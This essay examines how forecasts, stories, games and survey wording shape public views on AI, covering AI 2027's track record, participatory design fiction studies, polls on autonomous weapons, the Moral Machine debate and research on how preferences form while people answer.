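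*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from April 2026, listed 53 predictions and counted 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The 27 on schedule or better make up 87% of the 31 predictions with a clearer verdict. A critic and a supporter could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same list.

Marcus was right to doubt that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. By the authors' own grading, it helped considerably with coding but less with the rest of the research. His broader judgment, that the scenario was too early by "years if not decades", has held up less well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and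 AI experts had all expected it to be slower.

The story was less accurate about politics and public opinion. In its section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project, which the authors graded as a miss. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent an issue AI would become for the public, although they suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021, whose technical predictions held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

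Readers who use the scenario to decide what to aim for may find the technical chapters accurate and come to trust the rest of the story, including its account of what governments will do and how the AI will behave. The authors warn that their forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows. The early chapters extend existing trends, whereas the endings depend on political choices and on the motives of AI systems that do not yet exist, and a correct revenue forecast is very weak evidence about either.

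### Reach without a comparison group

Nobody surveyed a representative group of people before *AI 2027* appeared and then compared those who read it with those who didn't. Visitor numbers measure how many people it reached, but not how many changed their minds or whether most were already worried. Ticket sales or views would have the same limits for later works, such as the scenario *Europe 2031* and the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*. Even a survey showing that the documentary's viewers feared AI more than other people would have the same problem as Leiserowitz's comparison.

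Changes in opinion over time are no easier to interpret. Between the scenario's publication and late 2026, people also used new AI products, read about job losses and heard politicians argue about regulation. Any of these alone could have changed their views.

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection without forcing anyone to watch. They could invite a random half of a sample to see *The AI Doc* and later survey everyone. Suppose 40% of the invited people watch it, compared with 5% of the others, and average concern ends up 1.4 points higher in the invited group on a 100-point scale. The invitation persuaded an extra 35% of people to watch. If it affected concern only through the film, the film raised those people's concern by an average of 1.4 / 0.35 = 4 points. The method would still miss any effect publicity had equally on both halves, which was a large part of the effect in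 1983.

### A scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on how AI replaced office workers, who then spent less and so weakened the economy. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1%, and companies named in the memo fell further.

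The timing suggests that the memo mattered, but President Trump had also just announced new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. The larger falls among the companies the memo named are better evidence, because tariffs would not obviously single them out. But Citrini had chosen these companies as ones that AI threatened, so any other bad news about AI that day would also have hit them hardest. A fairer test would compare them with companies equally exposed to AI that the memo left out.

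Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal arguing that demand for software engineers was rising and that businesses would adopt AI gradually, giving the economy time to adjust. If investors had sold because they found the memo's chain of events easy to picture, such an argument could correct them. But they could also have had a sound reason to sell. An investor who raised her estimate of the chance of a crisis from zero to 2% after reading about a mechanism she had overlooked would rationally pay a little less for shares.

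In either case, a fall in share prices is evidence that investors expect lower profits, whether or not they would like the world in which that happens. Suppose an AI system lets people arrange their own insurance for almost nothing. Shares in insurance brokers would fall, but most customers would be better off. An investor might sell those shares and still vote for a party that wants the system adopted faster. Investors with more money also have more influence on prices, so a pension fund's view of the memo counts far more than the views of the office workers the memo describes.

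## Methods that use fiction to find out what people value

Researchers often use fiction to study which futures people want, something that share prices and audience figures do not measure. They ask people to read or write a story about a technology that doesn't exist yet, then look for values in the responses. But if a story can change people's judgments, it may also change the values that the researchers are trying to record.

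### Who writes the stories

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten years of scenario research in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They found 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. On average, two appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, compared with 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one published in 2022 or later.

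The table shows the number of papers by main purpose and by who wrote the scenarios, based on the lists in the review's appendix. "Expert" means anyone with a professional background in the technology or in the field where people would use it.

| Main purpose | Papers | Experts alone | Experts and non-experts | Non-experts alone | AI language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what people need and value | 22 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
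| Help marginalised groups imagine futures | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anticipate threats | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Explore reactions to new inventions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in only 2 of the 22 studies of needs and values, while experts did so in 12. An expert who writes about AI in clinics decides whether the story concerns jobs, privacy or the closure of a ward, and participants may have little chance to show what they think about anything else. In 21 of the 59 studies, participants only rated, ranked or commented on what the researchers gave them, and in 5 they controlled the whole process.

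The review by Barnett and colleagues shows that the method is spreading and records who judged the scenarios, but it doesn't record whether anyone tested the results, for example by asking the same people again later or by changing the plot. It also leaves out journals in ethics, social science and futures studies, which publish much of the work on these methods.

### Unfinished stories and changing morals

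Design fiction presents an imagined technology as if people already used it, in a story, a film or an invented object. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) describes four ways to study values with such stories. Researchers can ask people to comment on a finished story, change its characters or outcome, complete an unfinished one, or write one as a group.

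Liao and Muller's example of an unfinished story is "The Nanny Bot". Two parents who are going back to work visit a website to order a robot to look after their baby. They copy the settings their friends chose and start to adjust the robot's personality, skin colour and gender. The story breaks off there, and the participant writes what the parents choose. Researchers infer values from the choices and the reasons for them. Liao and Muller tried out unfinished stories with six volunteers and a short group workshop, and found that interviews were good at bringing out people's reasoning.

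The story also limits what a participant can express. After the gap, it resumes with the parents "excited to be bringing the nanny-bot into our lives". A participant who would never leave a baby with a machine has to contradict the ending to say so.

Techno-moral vignettes are short stories that show how a technology and people's moral views might change together. In 2010, the philosophers Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding set out a method for building such scenarios. They objected that most studies of future technology judge it by today's morals, as if those would stay the same. In vitro fertilisation is an example of a technology that changed morals. It left clinics with surplus embryos, which made stem cell research easier, and its wide use changed how people thought about the status of embryos.

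Researchers write these stories in three steps, which Lehoux, Gauthier and colleagues adapted for a study in Canada (*Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*, 2014). The researchers first review what people currently think is right and wrong in the area. They then use a list of arguments that often recur in such disputes to work out how a plausible technology could conflict with those views. For instance, enthusiasts promise more control over the world, while sceptics ask whether the same good could be achieved another way. Finally, they write a story in which characters take some of these positions. Participants discuss the story, and researchers look for values in their arguments.

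A vignette about Harbour might show people in 2041 who consider it rude to ask for a human doctor. A reader who finds this appalling reveals something about her present values. But the story also suggests, without evidence, that people will stop minding.

Companies can use such stories too. Geoff Keeling and colleagues have had product and engineering teams act out techno-moral scenarios with a facilitator. They aim to make the teams more aware of ethical questions, so the exercise can succeed without measuring anyone's values.

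### Two films of one technology

Clara Mancini and colleagues introduced a method called ContraVision in 2010. Researchers make two films about the same technology, one showing its benefits and the other its harms, and record how people respond to each. Mancini and colleagues argued that two comparable versions bring out a wider range of reactions than one. The two sketches of Harbour could serve as a written pair of this kind.

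Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Visions, Values, and Videos*, adapted the method to study technology for managing food at home. They made two cartoons. In one, Paula gets recipe suggestions on her phone, cycles to a collection point for her groceries, gives her leftovers to a food bank and cooks dinner. In the other, Paul orders an imported fish from his self-driving car, a drone delivers it, and a robot cooks it while he watches television. Both cartoons include benefits and drawbacks, so they contrast two ways of living rather than good and bad versions of the same technology.

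Twenty-eight British adults watched both films in six focus groups, three of which saw them in reverse order. Most participants strongly preferred Paula's life at first but became less sure as they compared it with their own routines. Many liked the idea of giving surplus food to neighbours but did not want to receive any. One woman objected, "I don't know whose house it's been in." Several preferred to give through a charity.

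A researcher who stopped after the films would have recorded a clear preference for the more sociable technology, but that preference weakened within the two-hour session. The later answers took more into account, though they may not have been settled either. Participants heard each other's doubts, and Nilsson and colleagues did not ask them again after the session.

### Stories by members of the public

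Researchers can avoid imposing a plot by asking people to write their own. In a 2024 study by Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, 106 Americans each wrote a short story about how personal AI chatbots might affect individuals and society. The writers also explained why these effects mattered and how the effects related to their own values. The researchers then sorted the effects into categories and compared the stories of different groups.

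The writers' explanations matter because a plot alone is a poor guide to values. Someone may write about a chatbot that ruins a marriage because they care deeply about marriage, or just because it makes a good plot. Writers may also find dark futures easier to describe, as Vicsek and Pinter's students did, so a collection of stories may contain more disasters than its writers expect or worry about.

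Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Julia Barnett have also used an AI language model to write scenarios. They used these scenarios to explore how well a rule in the European Union's AI Act might work, and later to help members of the public suggest policies. A model can produce many versions of a story with one condition changed much faster than people can. But the plots then come from the model, and the public only responds to them.

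Worldbuilding contests ask for much more than a short story. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the world in 2045. Entrants submitted a timeline of events, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a list of questions, and an original piece of art, video or other media. The rules required that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, and that the world had avoided major wars and other catastrophes and had a bright future.

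Such a contest produces detailed hopeful futures, which are scarce, but it can't show how many people want them. Every entrant was writing for judges, and someone who thought the best world of 2045 would have no artificial general intelligence could not submit that world. The entries are more useful as options to show other people, who could say which they would want to live in and why.

### Videos and dilemmas in Montreal

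The Canadian study combined films, written stories and discussion. The researchers invented three health technologies for the years 2030 to 2040: a shirt that reports a teenager's mental state and performance, a robot that helps old people at home, and a heart implant for healthy people with a genetic risk. The implant destroys cells that might later cause an irregular heartbeat. Each technology had a three-minute video and two short stories, one about a dilemma for society and one about a single character's dilemma.

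To make the stories engaging, the researchers followed a writing guide that recommended a single conflict building to a climax and a main character with at least one flaw. They used the list of recurring ethical arguments and advice from an expert committee to balance benefits against risks. They left the endings for participants to write.

*Assessment of a multimedia-based prospective method to support public deliberations* (Lehoux, Jimenez-Pernett and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which 38 people each attended one of four 3.5-hour workshops. After each video, they each named two or three desirable features of the technology and two or three undesirable ones, then discussed how to improve it. Thirty-two of them later joined 25 new people in an online forum. Over five weeks, the forum's members read the stories and posted 355 comments.

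An exchange about the heart implant shows how hard it is to infer values from such discussions. One woman was delighted that the implant acts before any damage occurs and asked for "two crates". Another said she wouldn't accept treatment for an illness that might not appear for 15 to 20 years, especially when an irregular heartbeat did not mean certain death. The two seem to disagree about how certain an illness should be before it is treated. But the second woman's refusal also depends on how dangerous she thinks an irregular heartbeat is, so a doctor's explanation might change her answer even if her values stayed the same. Another participant complained that the video had not explained the condition well enough.

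*Anticipatory governance and moral imagination* (Lehoux, Miller and Williams-Jones, 2020) analysed the discussions about people at genetic risk. Participants disputed important parts of the scenarios, imagined further consequences, put themselves in the characters' place and compared the future with the past. The stories evidently didn't stop participants from objecting, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have raised more objections without them.

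At the end, 46 of the 63 participants completed a survey. Of these, 85% said they had discovered effects of technology they had never imagined. Among those who had read the online stories, 98% said the stories helped them reflect, but only 30% had looked for more information on the topics. These answers are good evidence that people found the exercise stimulating. The survey didn't measure whether they would still hold the same views a month later.

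Four in five survey respondents had a university diploma, 72% were women, and nearly half were 60 or older. The researchers had recruited through groups such as reading clubs and through cultural events, seeking a range of perspectives rather than a representative sample. The moderator recruited participants, ran all the workshops and led the forum, and the researchers noticed his "convivial authority" over the groups. About a quarter of respondents said they had kept some opinions to themselves, both in the workshops and online.

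No official was waiting to use the results, and one participant enjoyed being able to imagine the future "freely without consequences". That freedom may encourage people to explore unfamiliar ideas, but it also lets them favour a technology without deciding what they would give up for it.

### A council that governs technology

The TechEthos game puts players in charge of such decisions. Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, who describe the game in *Ethical playgrounds* (2026), designed it for a European Union project on the ethics of new technologies. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 321 people played it at 20 workshops in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. About 30% belonged to groups the researchers considered vulnerable, such as refugees, isolated older people and people with chronic illnesses.

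Up to seven players sit at a table with a facilitator and act as a "Citizen World Council". Each table discusses one family of technologies, for example devices that connect to the brain. The game has three rounds:

1. Players read cards about three technologies, say what excites and worries them, and vote. The technology with the fewest votes leaves the game.
2. They discuss and vote on everyday uses of the technologies that remain.
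3. They discuss and vote on ethical issues that their earlier choices have raised.

After each round, players learn how their choices have affected three features of society, including inequality. If one of these reaches its limit, the players must agree on a response. They win if society gets through all three rounds without breaking down.

Local organisers wrote down what players said, producing 782 comments. Four of the researchers labelled the comments and discussed any unclear cases. They merged the resulting 475 labels into 84, and then into 25 values. Three values were prominent for every kind of technology: safety and reliability; equity, diversity and inclusion; and responsible use and accountability.

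In surveys at the workshops, participants were generally more excited than concerned, but their comments showed that they would often accept a technology only if, for example, everyone could afford it or nobody could misuse the data it collected. Such conditions are more useful to a government than an average score for excitement, because they suggest what a law should require.

The ranking of values is weaker evidence because it counts comments rather than people. If three worried players made 20 comments about safety between them, and twelve others each made one comment about fairness, safety would rank first by 20 to 12, even though four times as many people raised fairness.

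The rules of the game also affect what players say. The cards in the third round name ethical issues, so players may mention values because they have just read about them. Players have to vote to discard one of three technologies even if they like them all. They win by preventing a social breakdown, which gives them a reason to talk about danger. Mehnert and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that the game "participates in articulating values rather than merely observing them". They think it suits people who reason by discussion and compromise better than people with moral views they won't negotiate. They also accept that other researchers might have formed a different list of 25 values.

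Only 26 of the 321 players discussed language technology such as chatbots, and they did so within months of ChatGPT's release. Their comments are therefore weak evidence of what people want from AI now.

### Agreeing on a vision, disagreeing on action

In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a two-day workshop where participants imagined a future without first reading a story about one. The workshop was about how far developers should let others use, study and change their AI systems. Seventy-five people registered. More than half worked at universities, and most lived in the United States.

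On the second day, groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted ten years later and the part AI would play in it. They then listed actions that would lead to that world, followed by questions for research. The organisers did not ask them to agree, because they thought this could silence minority views. Afterwards, researchers sorted the sticky notes and discussion notes into themes.

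The groups wanted similar futures, with social and economic justice, strong communities, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and a healthy environment. They saw openness as a condition for all of this. Their proposals for action were much harder to reconcile. One group wrote both that openness is "compulsory" and that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some other proposals would have protected developers of open systems from legal consequences, while others would have made them liable for harm they could have foreseen.

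Asking people what to do when two long-term goals conflict reveals more about their values than asking them to describe a good world. If the workshop had ended after the first session, it would have appeared to show broad agreement. But people can all want AI to serve justice and still disagree about nearly every law that might achieve this.

The agreement may come partly from how participants were chosen. The organisers sought out people with experience in open software or in AI and equity, human rights, justice or sustainability, so it isn't surprising that those values appeared in the visions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias and say the method can't produce statistics about a wider population. The researcher who led the sorting had also helped to run the workshop, and the co-authors who discussed the themes had taken part in it. The notes were anonymous and came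 from groups, so they don't show how many people held each view.

### What a questionnaire might miss

Researchers who use these methods argue that people can't easily answer questions about a technology they have never seen. A story shows them who would use it, where, and what could go wrong. In one study that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, a participant said that clients hated how abstract most AI ethics tools were, and welcomed a method that dealt with specific cases.

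Stories can also bring out reasons and exceptions. If a survey had asked people in the British focus groups whether they would use an app to share surplus food, many could have answered yes without revealing that they only wanted to give food away. Fiction may also make painful subjects easier to discuss, because people can talk about a character's illness before they mention their own. Researchers have used storyboards with people who cannot read, and audio stories with people who are blind or have low vision.

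This is a good reason to talk to people at length about particular situations, but it is less clear that the fiction is necessary. The Canadian study, the TechEthos game and the workshop on openness had no comparison group that discussed the same technology without a story, game or imagined future. A skilled interviewer who gave people a plain description of the technology might have heard the same reasons. Researchers could also use a questionnaire to ask about giving and receiving food separately, once they knew the difference mattered.

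### Provoking discussion and measuring values

A story can provoke a good discussion without measuring what anyone values. Suppose ten people read the dark sketch of Harbour, and eight say that a council must always be able to overrule an AI system. If none of them had thought about this before, the sketch has succeeded in provoking thought. But to conclude that the eight value human control more than better treatment, a researcher would also need to know how many extra deaths they would accept to keep that control, whether they would say the same after reading the hopeful sketch, and whether they would still say it a month later.

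Some features that improve a discussion also make it harder to measure what people value. Nilsson and colleagues exaggerated their films to get a reaction, and Lehoux and colleagues hired a moderator who could get people to talk. Organisers who want a lively discussion choose participants with different views, but measuring how common each view is requires a representative sample. Researchers also need a separate test of whether the plot produced participants' answers.

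Even the claim that fiction provokes discussion needs evidence. *Public engagement with genomics*, a review of ways to involve people in debates about genetics, notes that the extent to which writing projects have led to dialogue is not well documented. The Canadian survey provides better evidence because it asked people whether the stories and group exchanges had helped them think. But someone can honestly report that a story made her think and still give an answer that depends on how the story ended.

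The distinction matters most when somebody acts on the results. The TechEthos findings contributed to ethical guidelines and to policy briefs for the European Commission. Liao and Muller suggest building the values they find into AI systems as rules or preferences. A company that did this with answers to "The Nanny Bot" would be using six volunteers' reactions to one story to instruct a machine that many other families might use.

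Organisers' own values affect the results too. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) examine projects that involve the public in judging new technologies. They point out that organisers must decide whom to invite, which facts to present and how people may respond, and that these choices are hard to challenge when they are hidden. In some projects, members of the public talked about what makes a good life, but their concerns rarely became part of a plan. Developers may also dismiss a concern, such as whether food is "natural", because nobody can measure it. Lucivero and colleagues recommend that organisers discuss their choices openly with participants instead of claiming to be neutral.

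Fiction can still be a good first stage of a study that later measures values. Liao and Muller propose starting with open-ended stories to find out which values are at stake, then writing more precise scenarios to learn how people choose between them. Smith and colleagues recommend large surveys to see how widely people share the priorities from their workshop. For Harbour, a researcher could collect concerns from a few dozen people who discuss both sketches, then ask a representative sample how much waiting time, cost or medical risk they would accept to meet each concern. A deliberative poll could add briefing and discussion before people answer. A survey built from those discussions would still leave out any concern that neither sketch had brought to mind.

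## When the scenario produces the answer

Researchers have argued for years over whether invented scenarios distort what people say they want from AI. One dispute is about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, and another is about self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit. The scenarios in both are only a few sentences long, so the detail that changed people's answers is easier to find than it would be in a film.

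### Autonomous weapons, with and without context

Campaigners for a ban on fully autonomous weapons appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) asked Americans how they felt about the weapons and then why. About 55% opposed them and 26% supported them. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops and, according to Good Authority, seldom gave humanitarian reasons.

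In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz put a similar question to a sample that was easy to recruit but not representative. Among participants given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure (figures are rounded). Support was higher in the groups that first read either that the weapons would protect American troops or that they would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

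Carpenter, who later tested with Kevin Young whether science fiction explains the opposition, objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had presented possible advantages of the weapons as facts but had told no group that the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. Sarah Kreps had found that polls on American drone strikes similarly inflated support by assuming that the strikes were legal and effective. Carpenter also distinguished conscience from preference. Some people will approve of torture if they are told in a survey that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but they may still think it is wrong. Carpenter therefore favoured asking a plain question and then inviting people to explain their answers.

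Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that most people know little about these weapons. A question without context records their first reaction, which may not be a settled opinion, and open questions can get unstable answers from people who have never put their views into words. Plain questions also have a slant, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, whatever they think of autonomy. Carpenter had already found opposition, so Horowitz had left out unfavourable conditions to see how firm it was.

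Carpenter commented on a shorter version of this reply by Horowitz. She said she had no objection to survey experiments in general, but objected that this one had people consider military necessity and ignore civilian deaths, whereas the law of war requires commanders to weigh the two. She was right that a one-sided scenario can't show where opinion would settle in a real debate, where people would also hear from opponents of the weapons. But her own method assumes that people who read no scenario don't rely on one they imagine themselves, and a later experiment casts doubt on that.

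### What people assume when nobody tells them

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) gave 999 American adults a scenario about a United Nations-backed operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot picks the target, or an autonomous drone, whose program picks it. The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

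| Risk of hitting civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 65% |

The last three figures are estimates calculated from the study's odds ratios. The jump to 60% held up in all of the researchers' checks, but the rise from 7% to 13% failed at least one, and the rise from 60% to 65% could be due to chance.

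The researchers also gave the version that didn't mention risk to another 300 people and asked them to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong people. Their average estimates were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who read nothing about accuracy had assumed the autonomous drone was less accurate, and a plain question would not have revealed this. The assumption explains only part of their reluctance, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer a human pilot.

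The researchers changed a fact about the weapon and left the plot alone, so the story's drama doesn't explain the large shift in answers. People can change their answer without changing their values. Someone who cares above all about sparing civilians should choose the piloted drone when she thinks it is more accurate, and the autonomous one when she learns that it is more accurate.

Two other common objections to the weapons mattered less. Telling some people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. Only 8 of the 216 people in the group that read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their answers. A month later, the researchers measured concern for human dignity, partly by asking whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose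 the autonomous drone, but this relation was not statistically significant among those who had read that the drone was more accurate.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. Their scenario doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the commander had already decided to strike, and people who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the drones anyway. A respondent could choose the more accurate drone and still want a treaty that bans it.

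Scenarios can also affect the people who respond to them. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found in *Breaking Bad?* that asking Americans in a survey for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase their support for such crimes. Rosendorf and colleagues therefore ended their survey with a short explanation meant to counteract any such effect.

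### Majorities for and against

Newer polls show that support for AI weapons depends heavily on the circumstances and options in the question. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. But if other countries developed them first, 53% would support developing them and 32% would oppose it. In Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% wanted their government to work towards an international ban monitored by a United Nations agency. And when a poll for the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) included the option of research without deployment, only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled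 weapons.

A campaigner and an arms manufacturer could each cite a majority from these results, but the answers don't contradict each other. If the 74% and the 53% came from the same group of people, at least 27% would have to hold both views. Both questions are needed to show that these people want no country to have the weapons, but want their own to have them if others build them.

People's ranking of different uses seems steadier than their level of support. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Responses to facts may also be similar in different places. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany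 and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

### Whom should the car hit?

The Moral Machine was a website where millions of people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should save, and which it should kill, in an unavoidable crash. The groups differed in several ways at once, such as age, gender, size, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight people gave to each of nine features. Their results, published in 2018, seemed to show that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over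 people of low status.

Users could not say that a feature such as gender should be irrelevant. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this mattered. Half had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

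In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues disputed this interpretation. They pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, and suggested that a car which treats people equally could also be one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option did mention killing. For half the questions, the share choosing that option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

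Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from users who went on to set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still clearly favoured saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the original experiment had found only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where people favoured those of high status in the crash scenarios but chose equal treatment on the sliders.

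This reply weakens the most striking comparison. A forced choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so 87.7% could choose to save women even if hardly any of them thought gender was important. The original experiment varied gender along with other features and found that it had little effect on people's choices.

The disagreement about age is harder to resolve. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally when they had that option, whereas the slider users favoured children. But the slider users had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started at their preference as estimated from those choices. This may have pulled their answers towards the earlier ones, although people who moved the relevant slider showed a similar pattern. Awad and colleagues say the two methods may measure a single stable set of preferences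 in different ways, or may bring out different parts of preferences that are still inconsistent and unformed.

### Preferences that form during the question

Psychologists had found evidence of unformed preferences long before anyone asked about self-driving cars. In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes in a later review. Gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

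- The safer bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

On average, both bets pay the same:

11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips

Gamblers first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and about half chose each. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Their preference reversed, although both questions were about which bet was worth more to them.

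Slovic explains the reversals by arguing that people pay more attention to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the small chance of winning it. When they choose, the chances count for more. In later experiments, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money. Economists repeatedly tried to make the reversals disappear, for example by raising the stakes, but mostly failed.

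If preferences form partly while people answer, no way of asking is neutral. Choosing and pricing make people think about different things, so we can't treat choices as true preferences that pricing distorts. The same applies to questions about an AI-run clinic. The dark sketch of Harbour draws attention to a woman in labour, while a table of survival rates would draw attention to the patients the machine saves. A bare question leaves people with whatever comes to mind, which might be a film or, as with the drones, a guess about accuracy.

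This theory doesn't mean that people will want whatever a researcher suggests. *Values and preferences*, a review of the idea, points out that "constructed" has more than one meaning. If it means only that context affects a preference, all preferences are constructed, including strong ones. Some preferences also stay the same when the method changes. People wanted cars to save more lives rather than fewer in the crash scenarios, on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's survey. Economists eventually eliminated the casino reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People choosing between AI futures have none of these aids, since a country may choose only once and wait decades for the result.

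The theory also makes a dramatic artefact harder to identify, because a reader who had no view of AI-run clinics before the story had no earlier answer for the story to distort. But researchers can still check whether her answer depends on something she thinks shouldn't matter. If she says the law on clinics should not depend on whether one ambulance got through a flood, but her view of the law changes depending on whether it did, her answer is an artefact by her own standard.

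### Testing an answer

The most direct test is to change the ending and keep the technology the same. For example, a researcher could give a random half of the dark sketch's readers a version in which the ambulance arrives in time. Those readers might take the rescue as a sign that the town copes well without its ward, so the researcher should ask them whether they think the two versions differ in any way that matters for the law.

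Researchers also need several stories for each position. The hopeful and dark sketches differ in their events and perhaps in how well they are written, so a difference between their readers' answers might come from one good sentence. Suppose six writers each produce a dark story about the same clinic, and readers' support for such clinics ranges from 35% to 55% depending on the story. A researcher who used only one of the stories could report either figure as the effect of a dark future.

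Comparing each story with a plain description helps show which story changed people's answers. ContraVision, which pairs a positive film with a negative one, can't show this by itself. The description should state the facts that matter, such as how often the machine makes mistakes and who can overrule it, because readers will otherwise supply their own. Even then, the description is one more way of presenting the clinic, so its readers' answers are not the true ones.

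Asking a reader separately about likelihood and value can show whether the story changed only her estimate of the risk. If it did, better evidence about councils could change her answer back. A researcher can also specify the likelihood and ask whether she would accept such a clinic if the chance of losing control were 1%, 5% or 20%.

Asking for reasons, as Carpenter did, can show whether an answer applies beyond the story. If a reader writes that nobody could check the machine, her reason applies to any clinic. But people can also invent reasons for an answer they have already given, so a researcher should follow up by changing the story so that the reason no longer applies. If the reader would still reject a clinic that inspectors could check, her objection must have another source. The researcher should also let her answer "neither" or "it shouldn't matter", and the disagreement over the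 word "kill" is a reason to test more than one wording of those options.

Finally, researchers should ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka got 836 of their 999 participants to answer a second survey after a month, which shows that this is practical. However, they used that survey to ask about dignity and didn't repeat the choice of drone.

### A worked example

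Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 people to read one of the two sketches, 1,000 for each, then asks them whether the law should allow AI systems to run clinics. Everyone answers again a month later. The table shows the share who say yes.

| | Hopeful sketch | Dark sketch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| A month later | 54% | 48% | 6 points |

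The first row shows that the choice of sketch mattered. Readers were assigned a sketch at random, so we can infer that at least 24% of people would have said yes after the hopeful one and no after the dark one. A researcher who used only one sketch could have reported a clear majority for or against AI-run clinics, depending on which it was.

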